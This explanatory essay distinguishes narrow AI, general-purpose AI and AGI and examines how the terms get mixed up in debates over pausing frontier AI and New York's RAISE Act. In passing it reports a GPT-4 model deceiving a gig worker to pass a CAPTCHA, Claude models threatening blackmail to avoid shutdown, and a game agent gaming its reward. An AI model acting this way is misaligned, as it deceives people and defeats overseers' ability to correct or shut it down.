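# Narrow AI and artificial general intelligence in arguments about AI risk and a pause

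## What narrow AI, general-purpose AI and AGI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data or experience how to perform a task, whereas ordinary software follows steps that a programmer wrote out. Researchers call a system narrow AI if it does only one task, such as looking for tumours in mammograms, and general-purpose AI if it can do a wide range of tasks, such as writing software, drafting contracts and proving theorems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means general-purpose AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to pause part of this development, and others think a pause would be a mistake. What each side is proposing depends on which of these kinds of AI it means.

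### Breadth is separate from skill

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks, and it can do nothing else. The best chess programs, for example, beat every human player but cannot play draughts, add up a bill or summarise a letter. Whether a system is narrow or general depends on the range of tasks it can do, not on how well it does them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, illustrates this with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and no use for anything else. The first large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) were general even though they were barely articulate.

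In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, the physicist Aguirre (2025) distinguishes narrow from general-purpose AI by what an observer can predict. Anyone can predict that a top chess program will make a chess move, but nobody can reliably predict which move, or they could beat the program. With general-purpose AI, even the kind of behaviour is uncertain. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text accurately, and the model gained many abilities its trainers had neither intended nor foreseen.

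Aguirre thinks engineers could probably devise a score for success at nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, and train a narrow AI system to beat people at that task.

### Why a text predictor counts as general

General-purpose AI means systems that can do a wide range of tasks, including many they weren't specifically trained for. Today's large language models are the main example. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A language model is less narrow than a chess program because it can do many kinds of tasks, even though it learns through a single one, predicting the next piece of text.

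A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. To train one to recognise images, engineers show it a picture, have it assign probabilities to possible labels, score it on the probability it gave to the correct label, and adjust the weights so that the score would be a little higher next time. They repeat this a huge number of times. They train a language model in essentially the same way, except that it predicts the next word of a passage instead of a label.

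Language models are first trained to predict text drawn from a large fraction of everything people have written, including chemistry exams, computer programs, translations and legal judgments. A model can best predict the last line of a worked sum if it can do the sum, and tracking what a program does helps it predict the program's next line. Training on this one task therefore develops many skills. Developers then train the model further with feedback on its answers to many kinds of requests, which broadens its abilities. For these reasons, Aguirre calls it misleading to class language models as narrow.

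Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further and suggests to Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a broader capacity. Human abilities evidently don't depend on language in this way, since brain damage can take away someone's speech but leave their ability to do mathematics or play chess. Language models still count as broad even if his theory is not entirely right, because whether a system is narrow depends on what it can do after training, and these models do much more than complete sentences.

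### Autonomy

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human direction or checking. A system with little autonomy supplies information and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, while a highly autonomous system, called an agent, takes actions itself.

Unlike breadth, autonomy depends only partly on the model. Developers can connect a model that answers questions to tools, such as a web browser or a way to run programs. They add software, known as scaffolding, that feeds the model's outputs back in as new inputs or has one copy check another's work. The resulting system can carry out a project, even though the model's weights may be unchanged.

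How well it carries out the project depends on reliability, because errors compound. Aguirre calculates that a system that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a 20-step job only about half the time if every step has to be right (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). The effect is still visible in late 2026. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of 70 minutes at an 80% success rate.

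Breadth, skill and autonomy can vary independently. The last two rows below describe the same model, Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026.

| System | Breadth | Skill | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program that suggests moves to a player | Narrow | Above every human | Low |
| Drone-racing system | Narrow | Above human pilots | High, within a race |
| First large language models | General | Poor | Low |
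| Claude Fable 5.2 answering a question | General | Often expert | Low |
| Claude Fable 5.2 running a software project for days | General | Often expert | High |

### Where the terms came from

The older terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" cause some confusion here. The philosopher John Searle introduced them in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Strong AI was the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and understands things. Weak AI was the more modest claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Neither term referred to the range of tasks a system can do, so a machine that did every human job without understanding any of it would not show that strong AI is true. Later writers used the terms in other senses, and Aguirre's table of terms lists "weak AI" as related to narrow AI.

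In 2002, a group of researchers settled on the name "artificial general intelligence" for a book they had started planning the year before. They still wanted to build machines with the full range of human intelligence, but by around 2000, according to 虎嗅网, "AI" had become a label for chess programs, spam filters and the voice guides in shopping centres. They needed a title that would set their aim apart. They rejected "Real AI", and nobody liked "Synthetic Intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and would later co-found DeepMind, then suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the book, was among those who kept the term in use over the following years. He tells Musser that earlier in his career, anyone who talked of real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase".

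The physicist Mark Gubrud coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on automated arms production and the dangers of new technology. Hardly anyone noticed. Around 2005, Gubrud, then unknown to the community, joined one of its online discussions and said that he had coined the phrase.

### Definitions of AGI

The term AGI was first used to separate general systems from narrow ones. People have since added further requirements, and they disagree about which ones belong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, contains eight AGI-related definitions. Language models drafted most of the report's prose, and RAND's researchers checked it. Most of the eight definitions compare machines with people, but they differ in which people and which work they use for the comparison.

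Expert-level definitions compare AI systems with human professionals. An undemanding definition requires a system to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. A demanding one requires it to match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new ones. Aguirre's "full" AGI meets the demanding definition, and he points out that no human would. It would have the combined intelligence of a large collection of top experts.

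Economic definitions of AGI are based on work that people would pay for. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", but Sarma and colleagues note that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many of them make "most". OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly used a cruder definition, which Aguirre recounts from leaked documents, of AGI as AI that earned the company $100 billion. The related term "transformative AI" is defined by effects on the world, and originally meant AI that caused a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could match every human expert and still not meet that standard for years because few firms had put it to use. Adoption can be slow; American factories, for example, took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across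 whole sectors.

Other definitions require autonomy. Under one, an AGI must be able to formulate and pursue complex goals across many domains without a person specifying the methods. Aguirre proposes reading AGI as Autonomous General Intelligence, meaning systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, because he thinks the danger lies in this combination. Another definition is based on a single capability, automating all or nearly all AI research and development, which matters because such a system could speed up the creation of its own successors.

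Two more approaches focus more on a system's underlying abilities than on its output. One compares the system with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, such as memory and reasoning. The other, associated with the researcher François Chollet, emphasizes how efficiently a system learns something new.

The choice of definition greatly affects forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues link the 69-year gap to the extra requirement that an economy adopt the machines, though they add that wording alone can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. The survey was also conducted well before the late-2026 systems existed, so the gap is more informative than either date.

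Superintelligence is a higher level of capability than AGI. A superintelligent machine would be well ahead of all humans, including the best, at essentially all cognitive tasks. A chess program is superhuman at chess but far from superintelligent. As a bare minimum, Aguirre imagines a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating closely. The gap between AGI and superintelligence is large under an undemanding definition of AGI and much smaller under Aguirre's demanding one. In ordinary speech it has nearly closed, and Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now use the term AGI mean superintelligence.

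### Training compute

Proposals for rules often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, because a developer can know it before building a system. None of the definitions above provides such a number. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that other models up to mid-2024 were within a factor of a few of that.

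If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum every five seconds without a break, 10²⁵ operations would take them about 200 million years. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need roughly 300 years, and ten thousand such chips, perfectly used, would need 12 days. (FLOP per second is a speed. Training compute is a total, and the two are easy to mix up.)

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. For a given design, more training compute reliably improves performance on clearly defined measures. Larger models almost certainly gain new abilities too, though nobody can say in advance which ones. But training compute is only a rough guide to ability. Better data or algorithms can produce the same ability with less compute, and models can also use a lot of computation after training, while they work on an answer. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's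 o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question in one set of abstract puzzles. Training compute also doesn't show how broad a model's abilities are, since a FLOP counts the same whether it is used for chess or language.

### The systems of late 2026

The best public models are clearly general-purpose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one underlying model under two names, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable. In testing before release, the model helped with software migrations that engineers had considered infeasible, designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It can also act as an agent. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes engineering work that runs for days, with the model directing hundreds or more copies of itself.

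AI is ahead of the experts in parts of mathematics. Fable and Mythos took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems meant to challenge elite mathematicians. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI says that an unreleased model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra then formalised and checked it.

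*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on ordinary paid work. It uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields including game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the largest took more than 100 hours and cost more than $10,000. An AI agent gets the original brief and files, and trained evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

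In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5% on the Index. Figures that Anthropic published in November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3% at high effort, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a very large rise in 13 months, though the strongest agent listed still fails more than half the time. The Index leaves out physical work, projects that involve dealing with people, and back-end programming, which the evaluation platform could not easily handle. These models are good at programming but may well not be good at dealing with people, so it is hard to tell whether the exclusions raise or lower the score.

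### Is this AGI?

After OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society noted that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

If AGI means breadth, it arrived before Huang and Brockman said it had. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, since language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

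Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined AGI more strictly, as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business. It screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students. When he asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course, it first built a website that was accurate but joyless, and didn't notice the problem until he complained. He concluded that Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI, and called it "Jagged AGI" because it is expert in most areas but falls well short in others.

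Current AI probably does not yet meet the economic definition of AGI. If "most" means more than half, the 41.3% score on the Remote Labor Index falls short even within remote freelance work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, got a similar result by testing models on its own staff's jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that October's leading models earned 65% of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later found that neither of those newer models, nor any of four others, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. However, scores on the Remote Labor Index have changed so quickly that this conclusion may not hold for long.

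Current AI is probably not AGI under the definition based on automating AI research either. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that examined Mythos 5.2 before its release, was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. People who care most about learning set a stricter standard. Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet first. On that view, a higher score at freelance work would not make a model AGI.

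A reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI when he welcomed the AGI era. According to 虎嗅网, he replied that the word no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept. The two companies had agreed to a fixed term in place of the clause that AGI would have triggered.

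## How arguments about AI mix the two

A simple argument against a pause is that AI saves lives and a pause would stop AI, so a pause would lead to deaths. This follows only if "AI" means the same thing in both premises. The first premise is most plausible for narrow medical tools, such as software that finds tumours in mammograms. The second is true only of whatever the pause would halt, which in the best-known proposal was the training of new frontier models.

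This mistake is conflation, which here means treating narrow and general AI as one thing and applying a claim that is true of one to the other. If "AI" means narrow tools throughout, the second statement is false, because a hospital can keep using and improving its tumour detector while nobody trains a larger language model. If it means frontier models throughout, the first statement needs evidence that these models save lives and that the next ones would save more than the current ones can. Someone could also keep both meanings and link them, for instance by arguing that a halt at the frontier would scare investors away from medical tools too. Either of the last two versions might be right, but both need supporting arguments.

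In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine a world whose only word for transport is "vehicle". People there argue bitterly about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, they call their car dealers to ask when the faster models will arrive. Fraudsters do well because buyers don't know what to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "AI" causes the same confusion, because it covers both ChatGPT and the software that banks use to assess loan applicants.

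They don't divide AI into narrow and general, but along a slightly different line, between generative AI, which produces text or images, and predictive AI, which forecasts things about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most predictive tools are narrow, but an image generator is fairly narrow too. The comparison to trucks and bikes also leaves out the fact that a company can put a general-purpose model inside a product that does one job, and customers may take the product for a narrow tool.

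### Hearing a limit on frontier training as a limit on all AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter whose signatories asked AI labs to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months (Axios, *AI's great "pause" debate*, 2023). The institute explained that the pause would affect only the few developers able to train such models, and would not ban all AI research or systems already on the market (*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, 2023).

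Some people took the letter to demand much more than it did. One critic quoted in Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) thought it impractical "to tell an entire industry to stop making money". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom the institute had consulted on the text, complained in the World Economic Forum's video *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that some people thought the letter banned AI research. Supporters of a slowdown still have to clarify what they mean. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "pacing" AI development did not mean stopping it, and that progress would still be rapid.

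Fear of broad limits isn't always a misreading, though, because some people who want AI development stopped would accept such limits. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, wrote that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure "we don't stop AI too much". Grace is weighing a trade-off and has not confused narrow AI with AGI. An opponent can reasonably reply that stopping too much AI would do more harm than she thinks.

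The same misunderstanding, with more money behind it, arose over New York's RAISE bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The New York State Senate's text of the bill, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it would not impose a pause. It would also bar them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through crimes the AI committed with no meaningful human intervention.

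The American Innovators Network, a coalition that City & State New York (2025) described as early-stage AI startups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against RAISE. On its campaign page, *PROTECT NEW YORK'S TECH ECONOMY*, it warned that the bill would "crush small startups". The bill had a threshold of $100 million in training costs, but the network said that this total counted all of a company's research over its whole life, and concluded, "So every startup will eventually be covered."

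The network was right that the total had no time limit but wrong about the research, because the bill counted only the computing cost of final training runs for frontier models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing by itself. The cost threshold was $5 million for distilled models, which are smaller models that developers train with the help of a larger one. But a company that only distilled models would have had no duties under the bill until it had spent more than $100 million in total, enough for about twenty models at that price. A startup that had its own modest tumour detector, or built its product on another company's model, would have had no duties.

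Marc Alessi, who runs an association of New York business incubators, made a different mistake in an opinion piece, *New York needs balance in AI*. He said the bill would put compliance costs on "deployers like small and medium-sized businesses", but its duties fall on large developers. JD Supra's summary of the law, *From Transparency to Oversight*, likewise found that it does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class.

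The claim about startups can be repaired, because a law can hurt a company it doesn't cover. The AI Alliance, which opposed RAISE on behalf of open-source AI, argued that developers could not control what others did with an open model and so would stop releasing frontier models openly in New York. Startups that rely on open models would then lose them. This argument is only about general-purpose AI, so it doesn't conflate it with narrow AI. Its weak point is the prediction that developers would stop these releases, since the bill held them responsible for harm done by someone else only if their actions were a substantial factor and the harm was both foreseeable and reasonably preventable.

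Money helped spread the simpler version. Transformer, in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, found that the American Innovators Network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Some of the ads presented RAISE as bad for startups. The claim was therefore useful to investors in AI companies, whether or not they believed it.

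Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the drafting of New York's RAISE Act, writing that it imposed broad obligations on "large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 2025 text did not require a model to be general, so it would have covered a narrow system that was big and expensive enough. Hochul signed amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the final law covers only models that are trained on broad data, designed for generality and adaptable to a range of tasks. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish safety protocols.

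### Crediting the wrong kind of AI

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for pioneering work in deep learning, called the proposed 2023 moratorium "a terrible idea". One of his reasons was that he saw many new applications of AI helping people in education, healthcare and food (Fortune, 2023). On its own, this reason repeats the simple argument. The letter's signatories weren't asking anyone to withdraw an existing application. Ng's own company, Landing AI, helped businesses use computer vision and could have continued to do so throughout the six months.

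But Ng's post, as quoted by Analytics Drift, also included the sentence "Improving GPT-4 will help". This supplies the missing premise and makes the argument valid. The disagreement is then about how much benefit would come from training better models during those six months, compared with what developers could do with GPT-4, and a list of existing applications can't settle that.

The American Innovators Network warned that RAISE could block "high-impact use cases" in healthcare, education and climate research. The warning holds only if those uses depend on models above the bill's threshold and the safety duties would keep such models off the market, which the network did not show.

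Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on narrow tools. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he also asks companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Someone can evidently believe that very capable AI will bring the largest benefits and still want it to arrive more slowly. Amodei adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He doesn't credit AI with the cure, so the story shows why a few years matter in medicine without showing whether narrow or general AI would save that time.

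People can also credit narrow systems with the abilities of more general ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call the progress in generative AI "genuine and remarkable" but say that predictive AI often doesn't work at all. Some companies sell hiring software that they say can judge how warm or open a person is from a thirty-second video, but they have released no verifiable evidence that it works. A manager who has been amazed by a chatbot may find such a product easier to believe in. The New Republic's review *AI Scams Are the Point* blames the tech industry for training people to use one term for wildly different systems, which makes the systems harder to criticise. The hiring example supports the milder claim that some vendors profit from the confusion, but it doesn't show that the industry planned it.

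### Putting different harms on one list

The 2023 letter lists four questions, which Coyne (2023) quotes in *Using AI to cheat*. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate away all the jobs? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? Existing models could already write propaganda, and a pause on larger models would not have stopped them. The last two questions are about systems that nobody had built yet.

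The Future of Life Institute's answers to common questions had the same problem. To show that AI was dangerous even if AGI was hype, the institute gave three cases. Researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons. GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out of websites. And a man had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. The proposed pause would not have covered the medicine model, which was narrow, or the chatbot, which was already in use. Only the GPT-4 case supports the pause, and it does so indirectly, as some evidence of what larger models might do.

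Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the mixing was deliberate. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, he wrote that the letter combined two serious concerns that "require very different approaches", one of them the risk to humanity's existence. He thought a pause in training was the only readily available step that would prepare for dealing with either. That would be a sensible reason for campaigners to be vague, but it is his inference about their motives. The institute has a simpler defence, since it said that present and future harms both deserve work and are not mutually exclusive.

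Critics of the letter can make the reverse mistake. According to ForkLog, the linguist Emily Bender replied that the risks were about the concentration of power in people's hands, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural environment, and had never been about AI being too powerful. These concerns are real and don't depend on AGI. But harms from today's systems are not evidence that more capable systems would stay under control.

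Narrow systems can do serious damage without anyone losing control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an 85-year-old patient who an AI tool predicted would be ready to leave care after 17 days. On that date she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but her insurance payments stopped. In 2013 the insurer Allstate wanted to use predictive AI to set its prices in Maryland, which produced a "suckers list" of customers facing steep increases, with people over 62 heavily overrepresented. Maryland refused to allow the tool. A pause on frontier training would not have helped the patient or the customers, just as a ban on unfair insurance pricing would not help keep a superintelligence under control.

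Arguments about AI can avoid mixing the two by matching each harm with the system that causes it and a measure that would reduce it. Legislators already do this to some extent. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, in *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law*, most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, whereas New York's RAISE Act deals with catastrophic harm from highly capable models. The think tank CNAS (2025) also separates the debate about AI's role in society from the debate about whether to prevent AGI. Some overlap remains. If an insurer used a language model to decide when patients go home, for example, the model would need checks for unfair decisions as well as for catastrophic risks.

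### Calling language models narrow

*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, shows the opposite confusion, treating general systems as narrow. It discusses three cases of AI doing what its developers didn't want. An agent trained to play a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA by pretending to be a person with impaired vision. Claude models sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut them down. The paper concludes, "Because these are narrow systems, dangerous outcomes are limited to particular domains".

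This is true of the racing agent, which can do nothing outside its game, but not of GPT-4 or Claude. Deceiving a gig worker and blackmailing a researcher are different activities, and nobody built either model specifically to do them. The mistake seems to come from having only two categories. Brookings defines generally intelligent AI as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, so any model that falls short has to be "narrow", however many things it can do. A third category, general-purpose AI, removes the problem because it doesn't require a model to match people at everything.

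Brookings accepts that developers must eventually deal with the danger from superintelligence, but calls general intelligence "remote" and repeats a remark attributed to Ng that compares the worry to overpopulation on Mars. It also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the word "narrow". In July 2025, it said that progress had slowed and that 76% of 475 AI researchers in one survey thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

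That argument is valid in form, since a broad system can be too weak or unreliable to be very dangerous. But it depends on how capable the systems are, and Remote Labor Index scores have risen steeply since then. Someone who thinks loss of control is a distant problem can still cite METR's doubt that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but can no longer rely on Brookings' account of slow progress.

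### Using safety checks made for narrow tools

Police forces were among the first public bodies to use AI for decisions that affect people's liberty, and disputes over facial recognition and crime prediction led to many of the checks that public services now rely on. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that these checks do not transfer to general-purpose AI. They examine four standards in the official guidance: accuracy, freedom from bias, explainability and accountability.

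Developers measure a narrow tool's accuracy by defining the task, collecting examples with known answers and counting the errors. This works for face matching, where the system has either picked the right person or it hasn't. But a summary of a witness statement has no single correct version, and it can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence in it is true. A good result on one task is also weak evidence of performance on the next. Relins and Birks point to an experiment in which computer programs that passed automatic tests were still often unfit for use, even though such tests make success in programming unusually easy to measure.

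Once developers can count errors, they can also look for bias by comparing error rates between ethnic groups. In free text, bias may lie in the wording. A model might call one group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed", and someone would have to read many reports closely to notice. Relins and Birks cite research in which models passed standard tests for bias but still associated race with criminality in indirect tests.

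For a narrow tool, an analyst can vary the inputs and see which ones drove a risk score. A language model explains its answer in fluent prose, but several studies have found that such explanations often don't reflect what produced the answer, and a police officer reading one has no way to tell. This also weakens accountability. It is fairly clear where the software's contribution to a risk score ends and the officer's judgement begins, but when the software writes an assessment, it does the analysis the officer would have done, and does it persuasively. In experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

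Relins and Birks think the usual answer, having a person check the output, often defeats the purpose. To find a mistake in a summary of a long case file, an officer would have to know the file already or read it, so the summary would save no time. They are just as doubtful about expert evaluation, because experts have no agreed criteria or accumulated findings to work from. The difficulty is greater because a general-purpose model can be put to a new use just by writing a prompt. Developers of a narrow tool have to decide what counts as a correct answer and gather data, so they face some of the safety questions while building it.

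They recommend that police forces choose narrow tools where these would work, and that an independent regulator gather the missing evidence. They want police to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until that evidence exists. The pause would restrict how police forces use models, but developers could still train new ones. They also want the rules to "follow the model, not the wrapper", so that a product built on a language model counts as general-purpose however narrow its job looks.

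Some of these claims are too strong. Checking can be much quicker than doing the work. For example, an officer can look up one quoted sentence in a case file without reading the whole file. A narrow tool can also be poor even if its faults are measurable. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the software courts use to predict defendants' risk is only slightly more accurate than guessing. The objections about accuracy and bias also apply mainly to open-ended writing. If a police force uses a language model only to sort reports into ten fixed categories, it can count the errors and compare them between groups, much as it would with a narrow tool. It would have to count again if the supplier updated the model.

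## The case for pausing general AI and keeping narrow AI

Many of the people who want to stop AGI are enthusiastic about AI in general. They think the danger comes from AGI and that other kinds of AI could supply most of what people want, so governments should stop AGI and encourage the rest. Stuart Russell endorsed this view on the website for Aguirre's essay, Keep the Future Human, and summarized it in three points: creating AGI is suicidal, people are doing it because they expect enormous benefits, and they can get those benefits without it.

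The third point depends on what narrower tools can do for medicine and the economy. Supporting the first requires explaining what makes AGI so different from a chess program or a chatbot, and Aguirre's explanation starts with predictability.

### Three properties that are worst together

Software can surprise its makers in the fields it works in, the kinds of things it does there, or the results it produces. Narrow AI surprises them only in its results, as in Aguirre's chess example, but general-purpose AI can surprise them in all three ways. This makes it much harder to test, because nobody can list everything a large language model might be able to do, whereas a chess program only has to be tested on chess.

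The first large language models were hard to predict but too weak to do much damage, so unpredictability alone doesn't make a system dangerous. As his reading of AGI implies, Aguirre worries most about systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, by which he means competence at cognitive tasks. In March 2025, he thought only humans had all three. An AI that had them could pursue a goal in any field without waiting for approval, and outperform the people trying to stop it.

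Aguirre expects that even an obedient general AI could do harm by replacing workers wholesale, giving its owners enormous power and frightening rival states into war.

Aguirre thinks AI systems are much easier to manage if they lack generality, autonomy or high capability. A personal assistant may be general and autonomous but not very capable. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and an expert system that only answers questions is general and capable but passive. None of these is automatically safe, but Aguirre compares the difference between them and systems with all three properties to the difference between a chainsaw and a pet tiger. He is less confident that such tools are manageable than his diagrams of overlapping circles suggest. He calls them "probably, in principle" manageable, and his answer to whether people can manage the most powerful ones is "a clear...maybe".

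### What would stop and what would stay

Aguirre would make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, used little computing power, or was reliably under control.

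Aguirre would add licences that get stricter with each property. A developer could train a system that was strong in one property without asking anyone. For a system strong in two, the developer would have to register it and show before release that the risk of major harm was acceptably low. For all three, the government would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training began, and the finished system would need an off switch that nobody could remove. The only outright ban applies above fixed limits on computing power. Below those limits, he would allow systems that combine all three properties, but only under conditions he expects developers can't yet meet. He hopes they will give up on full AGI until they can.

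He wants to keep what he calls Tool AI, which includes many systems that aren't narrow. His definition combines narrow AI with "human-competitive" general-purpose AI, which performs at about the level of an average person, provided that people have guaranteed control over it. His examples of human-competitive systems were the leading language models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1. A lawyer who drafts contracts with a chatbot could therefore keep doing so under his proposal, but not under a policy that kept only narrow AI.

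Guaranteed control is a demanding condition. Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions. Wherever the AI acts alone, he wants engineers to give a probability of failure and justify it, as they do in other safety-critical fields. Ideally they would prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always shut the system down. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but nobody can yet do anything similar for a large language model, so a strict reading of the condition would also exclude the chatbot.

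Geoff Ralston (2026), a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, made a simpler appeal in *Stop!* in November 2026. He asked everyone building frontier AI to stop working on general superintelligence and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI rapidly improves itself. He accepted that advanced AI would save lives, but thought specialised models could do this, and gave AlphaFold and self-driving cars as examples. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fits his argument well. It is narrow, and Aguirre says it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 did. Self-driving cars fit less well because, as Aguirre points out, driving is nominally one task but a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to do it reliably enough.

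Ralston also wants to keep more than narrow AI. He wants people to spread the benefits of today's models, including general-purpose ones. Aguirre thought tools were probably manageable if they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. After 20 months of progress, Claude Fable 5.2 would probably count as strong in all three properties under Aguirre's scheme. Ralston's appeal would leave it on sale, whereas Aguirre's rules would require its developer to justify it as a potential AGI.

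### Restricting autonomy and leaving breadth alone

Another way to break up the combination is to build an AI that knows about everything but doesn't pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a design, called Scientist AI. The paper's lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of deep learning. The paper also lists three properties, but they are intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions a system can take), and don't include generality. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but have no affordances.

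Scientist AI has two parts. The first, a world model, proposes theories that would explain the available observations and works out how probable each one is. The second takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates how likely the answer is to be true. It does this by averaging over the theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

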